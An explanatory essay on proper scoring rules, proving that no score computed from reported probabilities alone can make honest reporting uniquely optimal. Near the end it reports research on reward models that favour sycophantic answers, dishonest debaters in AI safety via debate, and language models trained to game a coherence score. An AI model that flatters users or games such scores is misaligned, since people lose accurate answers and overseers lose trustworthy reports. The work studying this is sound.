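# Why no scoring function of reports alone can elicit honest probabilities

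## Beliefs, reports, outcomes and scores

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast with a number calculated from the stated probability and whether the event happened. Scoring rules began in meteorology as a fair way to check forecasts such as "70% chance of rain", and have since spread to economics, psychology and statistics. Under the best-known rules, a forecaster maximizes her expected score by stating the probability she actually believes. These rules can only be applied once the outcome is known. For many questions that will take years or never happen, so some researchers have tried scoring the stated probabilities alone.

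### Belief, report and outcome

Suppose a forecaster thinks on Monday that the probability of rain on Tuesday is 0.9. This probability is her *belief*, p. The probability she gives to the scorer, the person grading her, is her *report*, r. She may report 0.9 or another number, such as 0.6 or 1, and the scorer cannot observe her belief to check. The *outcome* is 1 if it rains on Tuesday and 0 if it stays dry. The question has *resolved* once the scorer knows the outcome.

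The belief is a fact about the forecaster, and it may be wrong about the weather. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), point out that people sometimes call this belief the "true probability" of the event. They consider the term misleading, since two forecasters can hold different probabilities for the same event at the same time. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.9 is honest even if her belief is foolish, because honesty here means only that the report r equals the belief p.

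She might report a probability she doesn't believe because she fears looking silly if Tuesday turns out dry. The grading itself can also lead her to do this, which worried Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he described forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system". He explained, plausibly, that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect one's score than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way". He doubted that anyone could fully meet that demand in general, but thought it possible when forecasters state probabilities.

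### Scoring rules and expected scores

A *scoring rule* is a function S(r, outcome) that assigns a score to a report r once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain, each report has two possible scores. The forecaster gets S(r, 1) if it rains and S(r, 0) if it does not. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) presents this as a game against Nature. The forecaster quotes her probabilities, Nature reveals the result, and the forecaster receives a penalty that depends on both.

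Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that some researchers treat higher scores as better and others treat lower scores as better, and that the second convention is more common in recent work. Below, *score* means a quantity for which higher is better, and *loss* means one for which lower is better.

The most familiar example is the *Brier loss*, the squared difference between report and outcome:

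Brier loss = (r − outcome)²

A report of 0.9 has a loss of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A report of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way. A scorer who prefers to pay out money can subtract the loss from a dollar, as *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) does in its own rain example. The report of 0.9 then earns $0.99 if it rains and $0.19 if it does not.

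On Monday evening the forecaster does not know which of the two losses she will face, so she has to weigh them. Her *expected score* is the average of the two possible scores, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is:

expected score = p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0)

The expected loss works the same way. The p in this formula is her belief, whatever she has reported. For the forecaster who believes 0.9, the Brier loss gives these figures:

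| Report r | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss at belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The honest report has the lowest expected loss on Monday evening, when she must choose one number to cover both possibilities. It never has the lowest loss after the fact. If it rains, a report of 1 would have had a lower loss. If it stays dry, 0.5 would have had a lower loss, and 0 a lower one still.

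All of this assumes that she cares only about her expected score. Border's Caltech lecture notes, *Convexity and incentive design*, make that assumption explicit. A forecaster who cares more about avoiding a very bad score than about slightly improving her average might make a different choice from the one in the table.

### Strict and weak properness

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, whatever a forecaster believes, reporting that belief is the only way to maximize their expected score. The rule has to work for every belief because the scorer doesn't know which one the forecaster holds. For example, a rule that pays a dollar for the report 0.9 and nothing for any other is not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 would report it honestly, but one who believes it is 0.2 would also report 0.9.

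The Brier loss passes this test, but a rule can use the outcome and still fail. If the loss is the distance between report and outcome instead of its square, a report of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1 if it rains and 0.9 if it does not. A forecaster whose belief is 0.9 then has an expected loss of 0.18 if she reports 0.9 but only 0.10 if she reports 1, so she should claim certainty she does not have. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that at every belief except 0.5, the forecaster does best to report 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. At 0.5, all reports have the same expected loss.

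A rule is *weakly proper* if an honest report is always among the best, possibly tied with others. The extreme case is a flat fee. If the scorer pays the forecaster five dollars whatever she says and whatever the weather does, the rule is weakly proper because she cannot gain by lying, but she also gains nothing by telling the truth. Freeman and colleagues also object that a forecaster on a flat fee has no reason to gather information if doing so takes any money or effort.

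Sources also differ on what "proper" means. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the word only for the strict notion and warns that many other sources use it more broadly, so that even a rule that always gives a score of zero counts as proper. Readers therefore need to check which notion an author means.

The mathematics applies even when no forecaster is trying to gain a better score or deceive anyone. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how statisticians use the same rules to fit models, choosing the model whose stated probabilities have the lowest average loss on the data. If the loss is strictly proper and the candidates include the distribution that generated the data, then with unlimited data the procedure settles on that distribution. With a loss that is not proper, it can settle on a different one.

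### Where the rules came from

People made probability forecasts before they had good ways to grade them. According to Border, W. E. Cooke began attaching rough probabilities to weather forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, despite an American critic's objection that the public wanted forecasts in "unequivocal terms".

Brier's 1950 paper is the usual starting point for scoring rules. Its worked example has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice the Brier loss defined above. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 0.2 every time would have scored 0.44. The best constant forecast is the frequency with which the event occurred. Brier wrote that a forecaster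 would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat the system by stating only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

That argument concerns frequencies over a run of forecasts, but it extends easily to a single forecaster's belief. Border finds Brier's reasoning hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear proof of a strictly proper rule. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), Good proposed a logarithmic rule to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

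John McCarthy took up the general problem in a 1956 paper, which he later summarized in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy 1981). In his example, someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that occurred, and the first problem is to motivate him to reveal "his actual subjective probabilities". Waghmare and Ziegel credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of properness in its modern sense. He described which rules have the property but gave no proof, and he conceded in the letter that the mathematician Gleason had found an error affecting the case of just two possible weathers. Hendrickson and Buehler fully proved the general result in 1971. That same year, Leonard Savage used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

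### Hedging and honest uncertainty

Here *hedging* means reporting a probability closer to the uniform one than one's belief is. The uniform probability gives every possibility the same share, which for rain or no rain is 0.5. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.6 is hedging, and so is one who believes 0.2 and reports 0.4. The word is Brier's, but some of his successors used it more broadly. Jolliffe and Stephenson call any difference between report and belief hedging, including a report of 1 from a forecaster who believes 0.9. That report is dishonest too, but it is closer to the opposite of hedging in the ordinary sense, so the word for it here is *exaggeration*.

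Two forecasters can both report a 0.5 chance of rain when only one of them is hedging. The first believes 0.5, so her report is honest. The second believes 0.9, and reporting 0.5 raises his expected Brier loss by 0.16, from 0.09 to 0.25 in the table.

*External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a study of how well people's forecasts match events, found that subjects tended to report 0.5 when they felt they knew little about the event. These reports seem honest, but Yates still thought them a problem, because how much subjects felt they knew had very little to do with how good their forecasts were. A forecaster can honestly report a belief that reflects less than she knows, and no scheme for making r equal p will correct that on its own.

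### Grading before the outcome is known

Someone scoring a rain forecast waits a day for the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard for testing any forecaster as posing questions that are still open, waiting for them to resolve and only then scoring the predictions. The wait can last years. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a set of 3,000 tests from questions that resolve in 2028, more than three years after they published it. Scores that arrive in 2028 can't help someone who must choose between two forecasters now, or improve one of them.

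Scorers can try to get round this by asking about past events, whose outcomes they already know, but the forecaster may well know them too. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text, which may include accounts of the event a model is asked to predict. Paleka and colleagues add that for some new kinds of question there is no suitable past to ask about, and give questions about pandemics before 2020 as an example.

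Other questions never resolve. For example, nobody will observe what would have happened under a policy that a government did not adopt. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out to obtain good forecasts on what they call "otherwise unanswerable questions". *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) raises a related difficulty with forecasts of existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and long-range scenarios are hard to score objectively. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to record the outcome.

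Very capable AI systems pose the problem in another form. Even when the answer to a question is settled, the person grading the system may be unable to tell whether it answered correctly, because the system has more expertise in the subject than the grader. Fluri and colleagues proposed in 2023 that when nobody can judge whether a model's answers are correct, one can still test whether they are consistent with each other. Paleka and colleagues build on this proposal.

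The relevant kind of consistency for probabilities is *coherence*. A forecaster who reports 0.9 for "rain" should report 0.1 for "no rain", because exactly one of the two will happen. If she reports 0.9 and 0.3 instead, anyone can find the error by adding the two numbers, before knowing whether it will rain.

A grade of this sort is a *reports-only score*, a function s(r) of the forecaster's report that doesn't depend on the outcome. It is easy to compute, available immediately, and usable on questions that will never resolve. The Brier loss can't be computed until the outcome is known on Tuesday, but it gives the forecaster who believes 0.9 a reason to report 0.9 and her colleague who believes 0.5 a reason to report 0.5. Can any reports-only score make honesty the best policy for both of them?

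## The impossibility argument, premise by premise

A score that depends only on reports cannot make honesty the single best choice for both a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 and her colleague who believes it is 0.5. If the score makes 0.9 the only best report for her, it does the same for her colleague. The proof takes one line of algebra, but it is harder to see how far the result extends and which of its assumptions hold in practice.

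### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is that if a forecaster cares only about a reports-only score s(r), her best reports are the same whatever she believes.

To prove it, put s(r) into the formula for the expected score. The forecaster gets s(r) whether or not it rains, so at belief p:

expected score = p × s(r) + (1 − p) × s(r) = s(r)

Her best reports are the values of r that maximize s(r). Since s(r) does not depend on p, those values are the same for every p.

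Suppose, for example, that the scorer pays 1 − (r − 0.7)² dollars for a report r. A report of 0.7 earns the maximum of one dollar whether or not it rains. The forecaster who believes 0.9 should therefore report 0.7, and so should her colleague who believes 0.5. They also rank all the other reports the same way. Both would rather report 0.6 than 0.5, because it pays 99 cents instead of 96.

The forecaster's attitude to risk can affect her report under the Brier loss, but not under s(r). Under s(r) she knows exactly what score each report will get, so anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one will choose the same reports.

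There is also a geometric proof, which uses convex functions. It builds on the fact that, for a fixed report, the expected score is a straight-line function of the belief. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) uses this fact to treat scoring rules as a special case of a wider theory. If the score depends only on the report, the line is flat, because the expected score is the same for every belief.

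### What follows for proper scores

A score that depends only on reports cannot be strictly proper if the forecaster might hold either of two different beliefs, because strict propriety requires a different best report for each belief.

The only weakly proper score that depends on reports alone is a constant one, such as a flat fee. Suppose honesty is among the best reports at every belief. A forecaster who believes p cannot gain by reporting r, so s(p) is at least s(r). A forecaster who believes r cannot gain by reporting p, so s(r) is at least s(p). The two scores are therefore equal, and since p and r could be any two probabilities, s is constant. Waggoner and Chen (2013) mention the flat fee as a fallback in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, where they study how to reward a group of people whose answers nobody can check.

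This second result assumes that the forecaster could hold any belief she could report. If the scorer knew that she believed either 0.9 or 0.5, a score could pay a dollar for those two reports and nothing for the rest. Reporting her true belief would then earn her the most she could get, but so would reporting the other one.

Some scores have no best report. Suppose the scorer pays r dollars for a report r below 1 and nothing for a report of exactly 1. A report of 0.99 earns less than 0.995, which earns less than 0.999, and so on without end. The theorem still holds, since the set of best reports is empty at every belief. If the scorer accepts only a finite list of reports, such as whole percentages, there is always a best report, because one of them must have the highest score.

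In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests evaluating and training language models with a penalty calculated from their stated probabilities alone. The penalty is the largest profit, per dollar staked, that a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. By the theorem, a model that minimizes only this penalty has the same best answers whatever it believes. Andrews writes that "coherence is not sufficient for good behavior" and intends the penalty to complement other training signals, so the theorem is not an objection to his proposal.

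### Coin flips, long questionnaires and interrogations

Choosing the scoring formula at random does not avoid the theorem if the choice is independent of the weather. Suppose the scorer rolls a die after hearing the report r and uses the result to choose among six scoring formulas. The forecaster's expected score is the average of the six scores for her report, which is again a function of r alone, so the theorem applies to the average. The die must be independent of the weather so that someone who believes 0.9 and someone who believes 0.5 give each face the same chance. A secret formula fails for the same reason, provided that forecasters' guesses about the formula do not vary with their beliefs about rain.

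Asking more questions does not help either. Suppose the scorer asks for the probability of rain in each of fifty cities, and of rain in both cities of every pair. The report r is now a list of 1,275 numbers, and the forecaster's belief is a probability distribution over all the possible combinations of wet and dry cities. The forecaster still receives s(r) whichever combination occurs. Since the probabilities of the combinations add up to 1, the expected score is also s(r), whatever the forecaster believes.

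With so many answers, the scorer can catch a forecaster who contradicts herself. But a dishonest forecaster can avoid contradictions by picking any distribution and calculating all 1,275 answers from it. An honest forecaster who believed that distribution would give the same list, so the two must receive the same score.

An interrogation seems more promising, because the questioner can choose each question in light of the previous answers. Suppose the payoff depends only on the transcript, the full record of questions and answers. The forecaster's "report" is now a strategy, meaning a plan for how to answer any question at any point. Write f(t) for the payoff from a transcript t. Then:

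expected payoff = sum over all transcripts t of Pr(t, given her strategy and the questioner's method) × f(t)

Her belief about rain does not appear on the right-hand side. Her strategy determines the answers, and the questioner's method determines the questions, perhaps with some randomness unrelated to the weather. Someone who believes 0.5 can therefore answer every question as if she believed 0.9, and she will earn as much on average as a sincere person who believes 0.9.

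This remains true if the questioner is an adversary who picks follow-up questions to trap her. An adversary who sees only the transcript has to treat the impostor and the sincere forecaster alike, since both have given the same answers so far. If she doesn't know how the adversary will choose and prepares for the worst, the lowest expected payoff her strategy could receive still depends only on the strategy, not on her belief.

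Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a case of this in *AI safety via debate*, where they propose training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. They observe that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, because the judge has only the debaters' statements to go on, however skilled they are.

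### A forecaster who cares about honesty

The theorem makes three assumptions, each of which can fail: the forecaster cares only about her score, her belief doesn't affect how easy any report is to give, and the scorer has no information connected with her belief or with the weather.

Suppose first that the forecaster dislikes lying and would give up ten cents to avoid it. If the scorer pays her a flat five dollars, the honest report is her only best choice, because it pays the same as any other and spares her from lying. Many people seem somewhat averse to lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites experiments suggesting that this aversion is intrinsic and is present even when what people say does not directly reduce their payoff.

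Her honesty here comes from her own preferences, and a score that varies with the report can only interfere with it. The earlier score pays 1 − (r − 0.7)² dollars. If she believes 0.9, an honest report earns 96 cents, four cents less than the maximum. Honesty is worth ten cents to her, so she tells the truth. If she believes 0.1, an honest report earns 64 cents, 36 cents less than the maximum, so she reports 0.7 instead. A scorer who relies on a taste for honesty does best to pay a flat fee.

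### When lying costs more than telling the truth

A forecaster with no conscience might still find some reports more expensive than others. Let c(r, p) be the cost of reporting r when she believes p. She now maximizes s(r) − c(r, p), so her belief is back in the problem, and honesty is among her best reports when

s(r) − s(p) ≤ c(r, p) − c(p, p) for every report r.

In other words, a lie must never leave her better off, counting both its effect on her score and its other effects on her. Those other effects can include guilt, so the condition also covers the taste for honesty.

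Economists have studied such costs in detail. In Kartik's model, an informed person sends a message to someone who will act on it, and the cost of a lie grows with its size. One of his examples is the squared distance between the truth and the claim. To see how this works for a forecaster, let the cost be k × (r − p)² dollars, where k measures how expensive lying is, and keep the score 1 − (r − 0.7)². Her best report is then

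r = (0.7 + k × p) / (1 + k)

| Cost of lying | Report at belief 0.9 | Report at belief 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| k = 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| k = 4 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

When lying carries no penalty (k = 0), both forecasters report 0.7, as the theorem requires. When it carries one, each reports a number between their belief and the report that earns the most. Neither is honest, but their reports differ, and a scorer who knew k could infer each belief from the report. If a flat fee replaced this score, both would be honest for any k above zero.

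Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, derive a similar shift for any small, smooth reward that depends on the report. The report moves in proportion to the reward's slope at the honest report, and moves less if the penalty for lying curves more sharply. But in their model that penalty is the expected loss under a strictly proper scoring rule, so it depends on the outcome.

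Kartik lists three deterrents to lying: audits that may expose the lie, the effort of making up a false account, and the aversion to lying already mentioned. An audit checks a claim against the facts, so a scorer who has only the reports can't carry one out. That leaves effort, and many people do find it harder to keep a false story straight than to tell the truth.

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) makes this idea precise for yes-or-no questions. In one example, an organizer wants to identify scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If she asks directly about each field, an applicant can cheat every time by noticing only that every accepted applicant who said no to one field said yes to the other two. She can instead ask whether he knows three particular books, each familiar only to people interested in a certain pair of fields. The accepted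 answers are now three yeses or exactly one yes, so knowing one answer doesn't help him infer another. An applicant who notices only links between pairs of answers must guess, and he succeeds half the time. A slightly more sophisticated applicant, who sees how two answers together determine the third, succeeds every time.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are many acceptable profiles, a well-designed questionnaire can reduce a limited cheat's chance of success to close to zero. This protection depends entirely on the cheat's limits, and if he knew the full set of accepted answers, they write, "the principal would be helpless". An ineligible applicant also has no reason to be honest, since the truth guarantees rejection and a guess might work. Glazer and Rubinstein assume that some applicants tell the truth automatically, and design the questions to stop the others from copying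 them.

Lying about probabilities can even be easier than reporting them honestly. A forecaster who is asked for the probability of rain in each of fifty cities, and in both cities of every pair, has 1,275 questions to answer. To answer honestly, she has to consult her beliefs about fifty local climates and how they are connected. She could instead treat every city as having a 0.7 chance of rain, independently of the others, and report 0.7 for each city and 0.49 for each pair. Those reports never contradict each other and take less effort to produce, so c(r, p) is smaller than c(p, p) and the inequality above favors the lie.

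Irving and colleagues rest their debate proposal on a related claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Some false arguments are very hard to refute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the opponent can only guess where the error is. How hard it is to lie therefore depends on who is lying, about what and to whom, so a scorer who relies on lying being hard needs evidence about that particular case.

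### A scorer who knows something

The remaining assumption is that the scorer has no information connected with the forecaster's belief or with the world. Suppose it rains or stays dry on Tuesday, and all the scorer has is a faulty gauge that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A forecaster who believes p expects the gauge to show rain with probability

0.8 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6 × p

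Her belief affects what she expects the gauge to show, so a payment that depends on the gauge can give people with different beliefs different best reports. Those reports aren't automatically honest. Under the plain Brier loss, scored against the gauge, someone who believes 0.9 minimizes her expected loss by reporting 0.74. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct for known error rates so that honesty is again the only best report. No correction can help if the gauge is right only half the time, because she would then assign each reading a probability of 0.5 whatever she believed.

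The scorer could also look for signs of the forecaster's belief in her behavior, such as whether she takes an umbrella to work. This is good evidence unless she knows the scorer is watching, in which case she can take or leave the umbrella to mislead the scorer, though she may get wet if she leaves it. Other forecasters' reports can also supply information, but only if those forecasters know something themselves. Waggoner and Chen's proof uses the case of an expert among uninformed peers, whose best answer is the same whatever she has observed.

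A scorer with none of these sources might use their own judgment instead. Suppose the scorer thinks the chance of rain is 0.7 and rewards reports for being close to that. The payment could be 1 − (r − 0.7)² dollars, as in this section's running example. If the forecasters know the scorer's estimate, they all report 0.7, and the scorer could easily mistake the repetition of their own estimate for expert agreement.

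Keeping the scorer's estimate secret does not ensure honest reports. Under a squared penalty, a forecaster's best report is the average value she expects the estimate to take. If that expectation doesn't depend on her own belief about the event, the theorem applies as before. If she thinks she and the scorer have seen the same evidence, her expectation may vary with her belief, and her report will then carry some information about it. But she will still be forecasting the scorer's estimate. If she believes 0.9 and expects the estimate to be 0.8, she should report 0.8.

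Economists have studied this problem in the workplace. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when firms reward them on subjective evaluations. In the basic model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes it, a boss wants to estimate a number, and an employee can work to get a better estimate than the boss has. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own guess. Prendergast finds that firms may do better to drop incentive pay altogether to keep workers honest, but they then lose some of the workers' effort, which is the objection Freeman and colleagues raised to the flat fee.

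Something similar happens when developers train chatbots on human approval. They often use a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the scores that publicly available reward models gave to answers agreeing with a user's misconception and to answers correcting it. For a significant portion of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On those questions, a chatbot trained on these scores is rewarded for repeating the user's mistake.

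Mathematical questions are a special case, because a scorer can sometimes work out the answer from the report. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. If the total is wrong, the count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. This gives the debater a reason to tell the truth even though the payoff depends only on the transcript.

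This is possible because the judge's calculation supplies the outcome. A debater who could do every calculation instantly would see that one answer wins whatever she believes, just as the theorem implies. But a real debater who is unsure whether 221 is prime (it is 13 × 17) is also unsure what she will score for saying it is, so her belief matters. This approach doesn't extend to questions such as whether it will rain on Tuesday, because no calculation on the transcript can settle them.

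### What the theorem leaves open

When the three assumptions hold, a score that depends only on reports cannot elicit beliefs, but some forecasters may still report honestly. A forecaster on a flat fee may tell the truth out of habit. Under the score that peaks at 0.7, someone who believes 0.7 will report it honestly, but the scorer cannot distinguish her from everyone else who reports 0.7.

A reports-only score can still be informative about forecasters who aren't trying to improve it. If someone who has never heard of the score reports 0.9 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, the scorer learns that at least one of those numbers is unreliable. Potash (2026) found in *Latent Coherence* that such contradictions can be useful warnings. He gave seven leading language models short sets of records, such as the track record of a news source, and asked for the probability of a claim. In separate conversations,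 he asked how likely the source was to be careful, how likely the claim was if the source was careful, and how likely it was if the source was careless. The second set of answers implies a probability for the claim, which should match the direct one.

The models had not been specially trained to make the two estimates match. In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when the gap between the estimates was larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that part of this relationship is inevitable, because two very different estimates cannot both be close to the truth. The gap is still useful for identifying doubtful answers when the correct ones are unknown.

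That relationship could break down if developers trained a model only to make the gap smaller. The model could change either estimate to match the other, and the score would be the same either way. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, the indirect estimate was closer to the truth 64% of the time. Changing the indirect estimate to match the direct one in those 64% of cases would remove the warning and leave the model with two bad estimates.

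## How strictly proper rules use the outcome

Under the Brier loss, the forecaster who believes 0.9 and her colleague who believes 0.5 face the same two possible losses for any report. She thinks rain is more likely than he does, so her expected loss differs from his. Strictly proper rules reward honesty entirely through this difference in expected loss.

### The cost of hedging

A report of r has a Brier loss of (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it stays dry. At belief p, the expected loss is therefore

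p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the loss she expects even if she is honest, and no report can reduce it. The term (r − p)² is the extra loss she expects from reporting something other than her belief. For the forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.5, this extra loss is (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16, as in the earlier table.

Switching from 0.9 to 0.5 raises her loss by 0.24 if it rains and lowers it by 0.56 if it stays dry. She believes the probability of rain is 0.9, so the switch raises her expected loss by 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.16. For her colleague, who believes it is 0.5, the same switch lowers the expected loss by 0.5 × 0.56 − 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.16. Their beliefs matter only as weights on the two outcomes. If the score depended only on the report, the switch would change it by the same amount in either weather, so the weights would make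 no difference.

The Brier loss also works like a shop that sells rain tickets at rising prices. If the loss is in dollars and each ticket pays a dollar if it rains, raising a report from r by a tiny amount d has the same effect as buying 2d tickets at r dollars each. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.9 values a ticket at 90 cents, so she keeps buying until the price reaches 90 cents. If she stops at a report of 0.5, she passes up 0.8 of a ticket at an average price of 70 cents, which would have earned her an expected profit of 0.8 × $0.20 = $0.16. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a related family of rules this way, with an expert buying shares in a project.

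Other strictly proper rules differ in how many tickets are sold at each price. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reviews an equivalent result by Schervish, in which each rule corresponds to a set of weights on the prices between 0 and 1. The Brier loss weights all prices equally. The logarithmic rule puts about 25 times as much weight on a price of 0.99 as on 0.5, so it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more severely than the Brier loss does.

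Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes 0.9 but reports 0.5 raises her expected loss by about 0.37, while her colleague who believes 0.5 but reports 0.9 raises his by about 0.51. Under the Brier rule, the increase is 0.16 for both. As Gneiting and Raftery note, Savage showed that for yes-or-no questions this symmetry is possible only when the increase is proportional to the squared difference between belief and report.

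### The general form of a proper rule

All proper rules share one structure, which McCarthy and Savage described:

S(r, w) = G(r) + G′(r) · (e_w − r)

Here w is the outcome and r is the report, a list with one probability for each possible outcome. The list e_w has a 1 for the outcome w and a 0 for every other, so it is what someone certain of w would report. G is a convex function, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. G′(r) is the list of slopes of G at r, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Where G has a corner, G′(r) can be any list of slopes that keeps the line through that point on or below the graph.

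A rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G. It is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight segments. Gneiting and Raftery's version of the theorem requires scores to be finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity if an event to which she gave probability zero happens.

For a single yes-or-no question, r can be just the probability of rain, and the formula becomes

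S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r) × G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r × G′(r)

Weighting these two scores by p and 1 − p gives

expected score = G(r) + G′(r) × (p − r)

For a fixed report r, the expected score is a straight line in p that touches the graph of G at r. A convex graph never passes below such a line, so a forecaster who believes p can expect at most G(p), which she achieves by reporting p. If G is strictly convex, each line touches the graph at only one point, so every other report has a lower expected score.

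Conversely, every proper rule has the required form. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. The expected score of any fixed report, plotted against p, is a straight line. Because an honest report maximizes the expected score, G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The highest of a set of straight lines traces a convex graph, so G is convex, and the line for the report r touches its graph at r, as the form requires. Border gives a full proof.

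The Brier loss provides a check. Turned into a score, it is −(r − outcome)², and an honest forecaster expects −p(1 − p). So G(r) = r² − r, and its slope is 2r − 1. Substituting these gives

S(r, 1) = r² − r + (1 − r)(2r − 1) = −(1 − r)²

S(r, 0) = r² − r − r(2r − 1) = −r²

These are the Brier losses with the sign reversed. The gap between G(p) and the line for report r is (r − p)², the penalty for dishonesty found earlier.

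A rule with a V-shaped G is only weakly proper. For example, if G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p, the rule pays one dollar if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.9 expects the same payment from reporting 0.6 as from reporting 0.9, because both reports put the chance of rain above one half. Such rules can still be useful. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) looked for the bounded rule that gives a forecaster the strongest incentive to gather information before reporting. When she reports a single average, the best rule has a V-shaped G with its lowest point at the average she would have reported without gathering information.

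Savage called his own version of the theorem "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery later gave a rigorous one. Rules such as the logarithmic one are harder to handle because the slope of G becomes infinite at 0 and 1. Waggoner (2021) knew of no formal proof that every convex function produces a proper rule when infinite scores are possible. In *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, he proved it for questions with finitely many possible outcomes and showed that strictly convex functions produce only strictly proper rules.

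### Taking the outcome away

Subtracting the two yes-or-no formulas gives

S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = G′(r)

The slope of G is therefore the forecaster's stake in rain, or how much higher her score is if it rains than if it stays dry. Under the Brier loss, a report of 0.9 gives her a stake of 0.8, and a report of 0.5 gives her none. When G is strictly convex, its slope rises with r, so a higher report gives a larger stake. People who think rain is more likely want a larger stake, and they get it by reporting a higher probability.

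Suppose the score does not depend on the outcome. Every report then has a stake of zero, so the slope of G is zero everywhere and G is constant. The formula reduces to S(r, w) = G(r), so the score is constant too. A constant function is convex but not strictly convex, so a constant score is weakly proper, and no reports-only score is strictly proper, as the direct proof also showed.

The same reasoning applies to questions with more than two possible outcomes. If the score is the same for every w, all the entries of G′(r) are equal. Since the probabilities in p and r each sum to 1, G′(r) · (p − r) is then zero. Because G is convex, it follows that G(p) is at least G(r). Exchanging p and r shows that G(r) is also at least G(p), so G is constant.

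In principle, a very small dependence on the outcome can restore strict properness. Li and colleagues point out that mixing any amount of a strictly proper rule into a weakly proper one makes the result strictly proper. For example, a scorer could pay five dollars minus one cent times the Brier loss. The forecaster who believes 0.9 would then lose, on average, about a sixth of a cent by reporting 0.5, which is unlikely to motivate her much.

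### Comparing two reports

Strictly proper rules also meet a condition that does not involve beliefs. For any two different reports, the first must score better under some outcome and the second must score better under another.

Given two different reports, r and q, a strictly proper rule scores each higher than the other under at least one outcome. Strict properness means that a forecaster who believes r expects a higher score from r than from q. This would be impossible if q scored at least as well as r under every outcome, so r must score higher under at least one. The same argument, applied to a forecaster who believes q, shows that q must score higher under at least one outcome.

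A reported 0.9 chance of rain scores better than a reported 0.5 if it rains and worse if it stays dry. Gneiting and Raftery derive the general result for yes-or-no questions that, under any strictly proper rule, a higher report always scores better if the event happens and worse if it does not.

A reports-only score fails this test for every pair of reports. Either the two reports tie, or one of them scores better whatever happens.

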